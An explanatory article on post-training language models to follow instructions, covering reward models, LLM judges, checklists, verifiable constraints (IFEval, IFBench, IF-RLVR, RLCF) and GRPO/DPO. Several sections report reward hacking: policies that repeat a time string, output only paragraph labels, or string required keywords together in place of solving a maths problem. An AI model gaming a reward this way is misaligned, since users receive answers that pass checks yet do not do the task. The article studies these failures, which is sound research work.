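# Checklist Feedback and Verifiable Constraints in Training Language Models to Follow Instructions

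## How an instruction becomes a reward

Developers first train a large language model on a vast collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues a passage but does not carry out requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar.

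Instruction following is the ability to do the task a prompt sets, under the conditions it sets. Developers usually train it in two steps. In instruction fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write good answers to many prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for this approach with a model called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote or ranked answers. The fine-tuning data covered some 13,000 prompts, and the rankings covered 33,000. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

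In fine-tuning, the model learns to copy a written answer. In the second step, the model produces its own answers and has no target to copy, so each answer needs a score. A training run produces far more answers than any team could read, so the scoring has to be automatic.

### One instruction and its checklist

A user might give a model this prompt: "Write an email inviting my colleagues to Maya's farewell lunch on Friday at 12:30. Keep it under 80 words, give the time twice and keep the tone warm." The first sentence is the request, which is the task itself. The second contains three constraints, which are conditions on the answer. A checklist turns the whole prompt into yes/no questions, called items, that apply to every draft of the email.

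| Item | Part of the instruction | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the email invite colleagues to Maya's farewell lunch on Friday? | Request | A language model |
| 2. Is the email under 80 words? | Constraint | A program |
| 3. Does the email give the time, 12:30, twice? | Constraint | A program |
| 4. Is the tone warm? | Constraint | A language model |

Items 2 and 3 are verifiable constraints, because a few lines of code can count the words and search for "12:30". The programmer still has to decide what the user left open, such as whether the subject line counts towards the 80 words, whether three mentions of the time are acceptable, and whether "half past twelve" is a mention. Item 4 is a soft constraint, which takes judgement to check. Item 1 also takes judgement, because a program that searched for "Maya" and "lunch" would accept an email cancelling the lunch.

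A rubric resembles a checklist but weights its criteria. Lambert reprints one with ten criteria for a prompt about a museum exhibit, each tagged "Hard Rule" or "Principle" to mark its priority. Including exactly five artifacts and conveying intrigue are both hard rules, so the tag doesn't indicate whether a program could check a criterion.

### Three sources of a score

InstructGPT took its scores from a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict human preferences. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a training example. The reward model *r* gives a number to a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, and its training adjusts those numbers until their differences predict the contractors' choices:

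$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A reward model can pick up qualities that nobody wrote down, such as warmth. But it gives a score without reasons, and a charming email of 95 words may well outscore a plain one of 70. The preferences it learns from are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time. The contractors also hadn't written the prompts themselves, so they could misread what the user meant.

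A cheaper source is a judge, a language model that receives the prompt and the answer and returns a grade. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly published training recipe, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. It rated answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the mean of the four ratings decided which answer counted as better. No human has to rank the answers, but the same four headings apply to every prompt, and the judge has to work out what they require of this particular email. A draft that gives the time only once might get a 3 or a 4, and so might one that is slightly cold.

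The remaining option is to grade the items one by one and combine the results. The best early evidence for it comes from *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a standard test set) that splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions and reports the share answered yes. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, using both a single overall grade from 1 to 5 and the separate questions. The researchers converted both sets of grades into comparisons between pairs of models and measured how far the experts agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.284 for overall grades and 0.532 for the separate questions. The experts always gave the overall grade first so that the questions would not influence it. They had therefore already read each response when they reached the questions, and this familiarity may account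 for some of the gap.

The same study tested GPT-4 as a judge of the separate questions. It matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for paid crowd workers, and cost $19.40, compared with $1,416 for the experts. Prices that low make it feasible to grade many thousands of answers on several items each.

A yes-or-no answer can be too coarse for a checklist item. Qin and colleagues count even a minor deviation as a no, so if one hotel review out of ten has two sentences, the item "each review is one sentence" fails. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that draws partly on InFoBench, adds a third label, "partial". That label would seem to fit an email that was meant to be warm but starts warmly and ends impersonally.

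### From scores to a changed model

Whatever the source of the score, the training has to raise it without wrecking the model. The usual objective for the policy π, which is the model in training, has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the base policy (the same model before this training). The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may end up producing only a few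 high-scoring answers.

The penalty also slows the learning that developers want. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) further trained a model already trained on mathematics, using verifiable constraints and four values of β from 0 to 0.12. The largest value kept most of the mathematical skill but gave the smallest gains in instruction following. They ran each setting once, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

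Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one common way to climb that objective. An older method, PPO, which InstructGPT used, needs a second network to estimate what score to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO does without this network, which is typically as large as the policy itself. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the rest:

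$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{d}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer *i*, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and *d* is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the policy writes four drafts of Maya's email, and each draft's score is the share of items it passes. One draft passes all four items, two pass three, and one passes two, so the scores are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages *A* are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the best draft more probable and the worst less probable, with a limit on the size of each step. If all four drafts had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would give no training signal. With a pass-or-fail score, as Wei and colleagues point out, only prompts with both passing and failing answers give a signal.

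Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling during training. It needs pairs of answers collected beforehand, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. DPO then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

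This loss raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, both relative to the reference model. It has the largest effect on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the penalised objective above, so the KL term is built in. To get these pairs from a checklist, we can score two drafts of the email against it and label the higher-scoring draft as better.

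Training improves the score, which is only a proxy for what the user wants. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the goal behind it. For example, a policy could learn to write "Friday at 12:30 (12:30)" in every invitation. This would pass item 3, but the repetition would not help a colleague skimming for the time. The KL penalty can limit such habits if the base policy rarely wrote that way, but it does not fix the flaw in the score.

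### IFEval and the first programmatic checks

The programs that now supply rewards were first used to test models. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark meant to avoid both slow human graders and fallible judges. It uses only constraints that a simple program can verify. There are 25 types of constraint and 541 prompts, each containing one or more constraints. One type limits the number of words, and another requires a given word to appear a given number of times. Together they cover items 2 and 3 of the email. IFEval deliberately excludes instructions like item 4, because Zhou and colleagues thought the standard of success was too unclear for instructions such as "write with a funny tone".

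Exact checks still make mistakes. Suppose the policy writes a good 78-word email but puts "Sure, here is the email you asked for:" on the line above it. The program counts 86 words and fails the answer. IFEval calls this the strict score. For the loose score, the program checks eight versions of the answer, which are the original and those made by removing the first line, the last line, the markdown asterisks, or any combination of these. If any version passes, the answer passes. The 78-word email now passes, but so would an 85-word email whose first line is a seven-word greeting, even though the user would receive all 85 words. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

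IFEval also counts successes in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts with every constraint met. An email of 70 words that gives the time once scores one out of two by the first measure and zero by the second. Under strict scoring in late 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints but fully satisfied only 76.9% of the prompts.

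*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same contrast in its scoring. The benchmark adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, up to five, and uses a judge for constraints that rules can't check. Its hard satisfaction rate is the share of instructions with all constraints met, and its soft satisfaction rate is the average share of constraints met. If all four items are counted, the four drafts above have a hard rate of 25% and a soft rate of 75%.

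Programs that test models this way can easily be used to train them too. *Tülu 3* (Lambert and colleagues) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that gives a reward only when a check confirms the answer, and applied it to IFEval-style constraints as well as mathematics. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a harder benchmark, IFBench, in response.

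A high IFEval score, however, shows only that a model tends to meet the constraints, because the programs don't check whether a response does the requested task. For example, sixty words on tax law that include "12:30" twice would pass both checks that apply to Maya's email.

### When every item gets a yes

A checklist that covers the request closes that particular gap but may leave others. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), requires that an answer count as acceptable if and only if every item gets a yes. The list must therefore contain everything that could make the answer unacceptable.

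Ouyang and colleagues had a broader aim. They wanted a model to act on the user's explicit intentions, such as the instruction itself, and on implicit ones, such as that the answer be true. Qin and colleagues list as a limitation of InFoBench that it deals mainly with explicit intentions and leaves out truthfulness and harmlessness. A response can pass every item on a checklist without doing what the user wanted. For example, a draft email might invite everyone to lunch on Friday, run to 60 words, give the time at the top and again at the end, and say with great affection that Maya is leaving to join a competitor, a detail the model made up. The draft passes all four items, but the user can't send it. A fifth item about invented facts would catch the problem, but somebody has to think of it before training starts.

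## Rewards from constraints that a program can check

Of the four items on the checklist for Maya's email, a program can check two: the word limit and the repeated time. A developer who trains on those two alone needs neither human rankings nor a judge. Tülu 3, the 2024 family of open models whose recipe gave RLVR its name, learned from constraints in this way. Its objective is the usual one, KL penalty included, with a checking function *v* in place of the reward model *r*:

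$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the check passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lambert and colleagues set α, the reward for passing the check, to 10 after pilot runs and didn't tune it further. A function like this has no learned preferences for a policy to exploit, but it gives the same reward to every answer that passes, whether excellent or useless.

### A small gain in Tülu 3

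Half of Tülu 3's 29,946 RLVR prompts were for instruction following, and the rest were mathematics problems. The researchers made each instruction-following prompt by combining a random instruction from an older fine-tuning collection with constraints of the types in IFEval. The model was therefore trained on the same 25 constraint types that the benchmark later tested.

Even so, IFEval scores improved little. The version with 8 billion parameters went from 81.1% to 82.4%, or about seven more of the 541 prompts, and the version with 70 billion went from 82.6% to 83.2%. Lambert and colleagues had also picked the final 8B checkpoint partly for its IFEval score, which makes a small rise more likely. Some 8B runs reached 84.8% but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The team left the constraint data out of training for the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, because it hadn't helped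 much in early runs.

As the team weakened the KL penalty by lowering β, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across benchmarks usually fell. At β = 0.01, the sample answers to constraint prompts have no meaningful content. The team presented answers from a run at β = 0.1 as examples without over-optimization, and most of these make sense. But when one prompt asks for the length of a pen in centimetres, in five paragraphs, the model answers with only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5", separated by dividers.

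The same team found signs that models were learning IFEval's particular constraints rather than the general skill. They wrote a second test with 52 new types of constraint, and the 8B model scored 24.3% on it. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.0% on IFEval but 34.5% on the new test.

### The IF-RLVR recipe

Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, developed IF-RLVR to help models generalise to constraints they had not practised. They sampled instructions from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and added one or more constraints to each, up to six in some experiments. Random combinations can contradict each other (an answer can't be all in capitals and all in lower case), so they used a table of conflicts to avoid combining incompatible constraints. Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts.

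The constraints come from IFEval's 25 types, with wider ranges for their numbers, and from IFTrain, a list of 29 new types that the team wrote by hand, each with its own checking function. Some resemble what a user might ask for, such as two paragraphs or a certain keyword. Others drill a basic skill, such as putting every word in square brackets, using no word twice, or placing a keyword as the fourth word of the second sentence. Three of the IFTrain types tell the model to copy text from the prompt without acting on it, so the correct response to those prompts leaves the task undone.

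The reward for an answer is a sum over the *n* constraints in its prompt:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \cdot m_i \cdot w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the result of the check on constraint *i*, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that set how much the constraint counts. If each constraint in Maya's email counts for 1, a draft that is short enough but gives the time only once gets a reward of 1, and a draft that meets both constraints gets 2. This partial credit matters when a prompt has five constraints and none of the sampled answers meets them all, because an all-or-nothing reward would then give GRPO no signal. The developers of Instella-MoE and OLMo 3 both follow this approach. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the Instella-MoE developers reward the fraction of constraints met because it gives a richer training signal.

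Like IFEval's scoring, the sum has a term for every constraint but none for whether the response fulfills the request. *LIFT* (2026), a later study of constraint training, links this omission to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

Training used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs, so Pyatkin and colleagues could repeat it many times, changing one thing each time, to find out which parts of the recipe mattered.

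### Building IFBench

To measure whether the skill carries over, the team needed constraints that no model had trained on. They asked people who use language models what constraints they had tried, and wrote others themselves to cover core skills. They kept only the 58 types that a Python function could check. These include a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, words whose lengths are all prime numbers, and a response in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet.

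The team paired most of these constraints with requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, using only requests that had never been public. Human annotators checked each pairing, since a constraint about code makes no sense on a request for a summary. They also looked for prompts where a model could satisfy either the request or the constraint but not both. The resulting test has 300 prompts, most with a single constraint. In a second version, the model sees an ordinary request and an answer to it, then has to rewrite that answer to meet the constraint.

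The recipe for the training prompts describes no comparable check that a constraint suits the request it is added to. The table of conflicts only keeps constraints from contradicting one another. With tens of thousands of random pairings, some are bound to be absurd. Even the IFBench constraints can seem contrived, as Pyatkin and colleagues concede, because code can't verify many of the constraints that real users care about.

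### What carries over to new constraints

Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better than those limited to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on more types of constraint also helped. The team kept all 29 IFTrain types and added between 5 and 25 IFEval types. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval score, while the number of IFEval types affected IFBench scores much less.

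The range of numbers used in training constraints also affects how well a model follows them. In one experiment, the model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on separate ranges like these gave consistently lower IFEval scores than training on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values did as well as training on the matching range, and often better. So a model that can keep to 30 sentences has not fully learned to keep to 10, which suggests that some of what it learns is narrower than a general ability to count sentences.

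The team also removed whole categories of constraint from training. Leaving out length limits or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or formatting had little effect, with the model still scoring about 89.7%. The model had the least left to learn in those last two categories. Before training, it already met 94.2% of the formatting constraints and 82.9% of those on letter case, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length. The small effect therefore may not mean that skill transfers between categories.

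IF-RLVR can also start from a model with no instruction training. Llama 3.1 8B reached 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench when training started from the raw model, whereas the Tülu 3 DPO model, which descends from it, reached 92.2% and 44.6%. Qwen2.5-7B also scored higher on IFBench when training started from the raw model (53.7%) than from the instruction-tuned one (45.9%). The raw models used a template that has the model reason before it answers, with room for about 10,000 tokens and no KL penalty. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning for the better results on new constraints, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether instruction tuning itself lowers the scores.

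For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, training only on rewriting tasks cut the ordinary IFBench score from 45.9% to 34.7%. Training on a mix of rewriting tasks and ordinary prompts raised it to 54.8% but lowered the IFEval score by 2.5 points.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

The checking functions can produce training pairs for DPO as easily as rewards. To compare DPO with training on rewards, Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. Each pair had a better answer that met every constraint and a worse answer that missed at least one. This gave 31,751 prompts, which they used for both methods.

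| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after fine-tuning | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 after fine-tuning | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after fine-tuning and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 after fine-tuning and DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

When training started from the stronger model, GRPO scored ten points higher than DPO on IFEval. DPO's 79.7% is no better than the 81.1% that this model scored before any extra training, although the first figure may come from strict scoring and the second from loose scoring.

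A likely reason is that DPO learns mostly from easy prompts, where there is a correct answer to put in the pair. The best of the five models met every constraint on only 26% of the prompts, and the worst on 6%. Of the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% to prompts with five. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts. With GRPO, the policy keeps producing new answers, and each one gets a score however hard the prompt is.

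On IFBench, however, the gap between 29.3% and 30.6% is about four prompts out of 300. The final IF-RLVR model, also trained with GRPO, reached 44.6% on IFBench, so much of that score must come from the data or the length of training rather than the choice of algorithm.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes building a model for a company's internal use, reports a similar result with DPO. Training with DPO on the team's constraint data did not improve instruction following and made answers about one and a half times as long. The team switched to GRPO with checking functions, and the constraint scores rose quickly, but the answers became much shorter and less informative. In one case, the prompt required certain initials, and the model wrote them without answering the user's question.

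### What the gain cost

The main run started from the Tülu 3 DPO model with 8 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks before and after this training.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Familiar verifiable constraints | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | New verifiable constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo's answers to ordinary requests, according to a judge | 33.5 | 21.3 |
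| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across academic subjects | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 68.7 | 68.9 |

(The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for IFBench, but its tables list that figure for a Qwen model and 44.6 for this one.)

The model became much better at following constraints, including types that were not in its training. Its score on IFBench constraints about word choice, such as the alphabet rule, rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. On IFEval, this RLVR stage added 11.1 points, compared with 1.3 for Tülu 3's own RLVR stage.

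The model's AlpacaEval win rate, by contrast, fell by more than a third, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight. Tülu 3's gentler training had raised the score by a point. AlpacaEval consists of the kind of requests people ordinarily make, so the trained model had become worse at answering even when a request had no artificial constraints.

In a second test, GPT-4.1 rated answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It saw each prompt with its constraint removed. On both benchmarks, it gave higher ratings to the answers from before training. Part of that difference would appear even if training had done no damage, because the trained model follows the constraints more often. An answer whose words start with successive letters of the alphabet looks bizarre to a judge that hasn't seen the rule. The AlpacaEval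 result is harder to explain without damage from training.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a series of reasoning models, describes the same problem in early experiments where a rule-based checker provided the only reward. Scores fell on Arena-Hard, another test of general answer quality. The developers explain that a badly written summary still earns full reward if the prompt asked for at most 300 words and the summary has fewer.

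### The flower-shop problem

An over-trained model's answer to a school exercise is an extreme example of this. In the exercise, a shop sells 20 pots of flowers a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more pots a day for every yuan it takes off the price. The user asks which price cut gives the highest daily profit, and what that profit is. For a cut of *x* yuan, the daily profit is (40 − *x*)(20 + 25*x*), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when the cut is 19.6 yuan.

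The prompt then adds constraints unrelated to flowers. The answer must have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections. The model's answer only repeats the five required words in bold type, without stating a price or a profit or forming a sentence.

A good, if odd, answer to this prompt would solve the problem and then add enough padding to satisfy the remaining constraints. But a long enough string of keywords also passes every check, so it earns the same reward. A clear solution of 300 words loses credit for being too short. If GRPO samples a group with several clear solutions and one long string of keywords, the string gets the highest score and becomes more probable. Repeating five words is also easier to do reliably than solving a problem and counting to 972, so later groups will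 contain more such strings.

This conflict arises partly from pairing requests and constraints at random, since hardly any user would write this prompt. Better matched constraints would make the conflict rarer but would not remove it. The word limit in NVIDIA's example is natural, and a bad summary still passes.

### Adding a preference reward model

To make the request count again, Pyatkin and colleagues brought back the reward model that RLVR had removed. The program still checks the constraints and returns *V*. A general reward model, trained on preferences for Tülu 3, gives the whole answer a score *S*, and the final reward *F* depends on both:

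$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

This α is a threshold, unrelated to the α in Tülu 3's objective. The team set it to 7, roughly the reward model's average score. An answer that meets no constraint gets no points for being well written. Among answers that meet at least one, those that the reward model scores above 7 gain a point, and the others lose half a point.

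If each constraint on Maya's email is worth 1, a charming draft that gives the time only once gets 1 + 1 = 2, while a dull draft that meets both constraints gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Under these weights, the reward model's score can therefore outweigh a constraint. At other times the reward model has no influence. If every draft in a group meets a constraint and scores below 7, all of them lose the same half point, and GRPO's comparison with the group average cancels it. This is most likely on prompts with strange constraints, where even the best possible answer reads badly.

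After 1,100 steps, the model trained this way scored 86.1% on IFEval, 30% on IFBench and 31.6% on AlpacaEval, which measures general quality. Its AlpacaEval score was much closer to the starting model's 33.5% than to the 21.3% that followed plain IF-RLVR. But it gained fewer than five points on IFBench, compared with 19 for plain IF-RLVR. Pyatkin and colleagues call this a good balance and describe the loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval at most. Some of the shortfall may come from a shorter run with half as many answers per prompt.

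Lambert and colleagues had earlier advised against this kind of mixture. In their experiments, adding reward-model scores to the verifiable reward made results noisier, and the checks alone did better. But they tested it on school mathematics, where the check compares the final number with the correct one. A reward model can add little except errors there, because the check already covers the request. Constraint checks don't measure whether a response fulfills the rest of the request, so even a noisy signal of that may be useful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tries the likelihood of the answer as another source for that signal.

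### A narrower range of answers

Benchmark scores like these describe what a model typically does in one attempt. Wei and colleagues measured how constraint training affects what a model can do in up to 32 attempts. They trained two raw Qwen models on IFTrain constraints, with a reward only when a response met every constraint, and then had them solve competition mathematics problems. As the constraint training went on, the models found a correct answer to fewer problems, whether the researchers drew 4 samples per problem or 32. On a fixed set of problems, the share with no correct answer among the samples rose from 20.3% to 64.1%.

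They call this verifier-induced support reshaping. The "support" is the set of successful answers that a model produces often enough to turn up in a fixed number of samples. An answer can drop out of that set without becoming impossible, and this seems to be what happened. Before training, the models tended to open with phrases such as "To solve" or "Let's" and work step by step. Afterwards, they opened with "Answer" and gave a result straight away. The models' probabilities changed most at the first token, where "Answer" rose from 1.9% in one model and 0.4% in the other to become the most likely choice.

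To test whether the opening caused the failures, Wei and colleagues forced the trained models to begin with a step-by-step phrase. Both models could then solve more problems in both sets tested, so the training had hidden at least some of their mathematical ability rather than destroyed it. The reverse test, forcing the untrained models to open with an answer, had less clear results. It hurt one model but left the other no worse, and sometimes better.

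The direct openings were also hard to prevent. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 50 step-by-step solutions before the constraint training. In the best case this delayed the direct openings until about step 70, but by step 100 every version opened directly.

This may help explain a detail in the IF-RLVR results. The raw Qwen2.5-7B model scored only 15.3% on school mathematics after training on constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to its lack of any other instruction training. The constraint training may also have lowered the score, but they don't report a score from before it. The Tülu 3 model, which had already learned to answer ordinary questions, lost only about one point.

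A narrower range also affects what a model can learn next, because GRPO needs prompts with both right and wrong answers. When Wei and colleagues followed the constraint training with mathematics training, a third of the problems had mixed results at first, but only 1.6% did twenty steps later. Nearly half of the problems then had only correct answers and about half had only wrong ones, so GRPO had almost nothing left to learn from. Mathematics training also narrowed the range. After it, one model's average rate of meeting IFEval's constraints rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts it could satisfy in at least one of 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points.

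The results are less discouraging for prompts that combine a mathematics problem with a constraint. In a separate run, the share of answers that were both correct and compliant rose from 9.4% to 14.8% after constraint training, but only to 11.8% after mathematics training. Nearly all of the rise came from better compliance, since correctness hardly changed. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

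Wei and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to sort answers to the instruction prompts themselves by substance. It labelled an answer a shortcut if the answer relied on something superficial to pass, such as very brief text, a stock opening or many placeholders. Shortcuts made up 4.5% of answers before training and 40.1% at the end. Among the final model's answers that passed every check, 73.5% were shortcuts. Some of the very brief answers may have been all that the user needed, but it is unlikely that most were.

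## Checklists written for each prompt

A program can't tell whether Maya's email is an invitation or whether it sounds warm. Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF) includes both criteria in the reward. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues introduced the method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025. A language model writes a separate checklist for each prompt, a judge and some programs grade answers against it, and the grades determine which answers the policy learns to prefer. The team used prompts that people had typed to a chatbot and added no constraints to them, which largely avoids absurd pairings like the flower shop and its 972 words.

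### What a complete list requires

In RLCF, an answer is acceptable if and only if every checklist item gets a "yes", so the checklist must include every essential requirement and nothing optional.

To meet the definition, Viswanathan and colleagues want lists to be natural, meaning that the instruction entails every item, and comprehensive, meaning that the items cover most relevant aspects of quality. Covering only most aspects falls short of the definition, because an answer can pass every item and still fail on an aspect the list omits. They also want items to be objective, so that automatic checking is easier, and atomic, so that each tests one thing, unlike "Is the email warm and under 80 words?" Ease of checking matters because, in reinforcement learning, rewarding a bad answer often does more harm than failing to reward a good one.

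### Deriving items from failed drafts

The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a model to extract one from the instruction. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues had done this in *TICKing All the Boxes* to evaluate answers. With this direct method, the items may only repeat the instruction, as the four items for Maya's email do.

The candidate-based method starts from answers instead. Four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each answer the prompt, so the answers vary in quality. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then uses them to write a checklist of all the ways an answer could fail and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

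Suppose one of the small models addresses the invitation to Maya herself, and another makes up a reason for her leaving. The 72B model might then add two items to the checklist, one about who receives the email and one about invented facts. The second item would catch the draft that says Maya is leaving for a competitor. But if none of the four small models invents anything, the 72B model has to generate that item without an example. The policy may also fail later in a way that none of the sample answers did.

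Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on InFoBench prompts. They hand-rated the lists for 50 prompts from the easier half of InFoBench, and had GPT-4o rate the lists for all 500 prompts without telling it which method had produced each list.

| Property | Candidate-based, manual | Direct, manual | Candidate-based, GPT-4o | Direct, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
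| Objective | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Comprehensive | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Atomic | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |

The candidate-based lists did better overall in both reviews, but the researchers rated them as more complete and GPT-4o rated them as less complete. The paper's claim that the two reviews point in the same direction therefore doesn't hold for comprehensiveness. Either the raters or the prompts could explain the disagreement, since both differed between the reviews. If the prompts caused it, the method may lose its advantage on harder instructions, where a complete list is hardest to write.

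Training results give a better reason to prefer the candidate-based lists. A model trained with them met all constraints on 75.3% of FollowBench instructions, compared with 72.8% for a model trained with direct lists. On strict prompt-level IFEval, the model started at 72.5% and scored 72.6% after training with candidate-based lists, but fell to 69.5% with direct lists. The two methods were level on InFoBench. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a model already trained to follow instructions learns little from a list that restates the prompt, but can learn something new from a list based on failures.

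### Grading two answers

The training prompts come from WildChat, excluding conversations that were toxic, not in English, or longer than two turns. The team used the candidate-based method to write checklists for 130,000 of these prompts and released the result as a dataset called WildChecklists.

For each prompt, the policy writes two answers at a sampling temperature of 1.3, high enough to make them differ. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, grades each answer from 0 to 100 on each checklist item, which is a yes/no question. Because single grades vary, it grades each item 25 times, and the mean is the judge's score for that item. Under the grading instructions, a 75 means the answer is fully acceptable but could be a little better, and any critical error means a 0.

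A program also checks some items. A model is asked to write a Python function if and only if the function can check the item exactly. To discourage guesswork, the model is told that a reliable human expert will handle all other items, and that it should defer to this expert 95% of the time. The expert is fictional, and the judge alone scores those items. When there is a program, it gives 0 or 100, and the item's score is the average of the program's score and the judge's. If Maya's invitation runs to 85 words, the program gives it 0 for length. If the judge, which is unreliable at counting, gives it 90, the item scores 45.

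The score for the whole answer is an average of the item scores $s_i$, weighted by their importance $w_i$:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

One of the paper's examples is a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The checklist asks whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation, and both items have a weight of 100. One answer is "¡Hola, ¿cómo estás?". The other is a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. The paper gives each answer one judge score, 95.2 for the first and 0 for the second, and a program score of 100 for both. To work out a total, assume that the judge's score applies to both items and that the program checks only the first:

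$$S_{\text{good}}=\frac{100\cdot\frac{100+95.2}{2}+100\cdot 95.2}{200}=96.4 \qquad S_{\text{bad}}=\frac{100\cdot\frac{100+0}{2}+100\cdot 0}{200}=25$$

The program was wrong about the jumble, perhaps because it only checked for signs of Spanish such as accented letters. Because of the judge's zero, the good translation still wins by 71 points despite this mistake.

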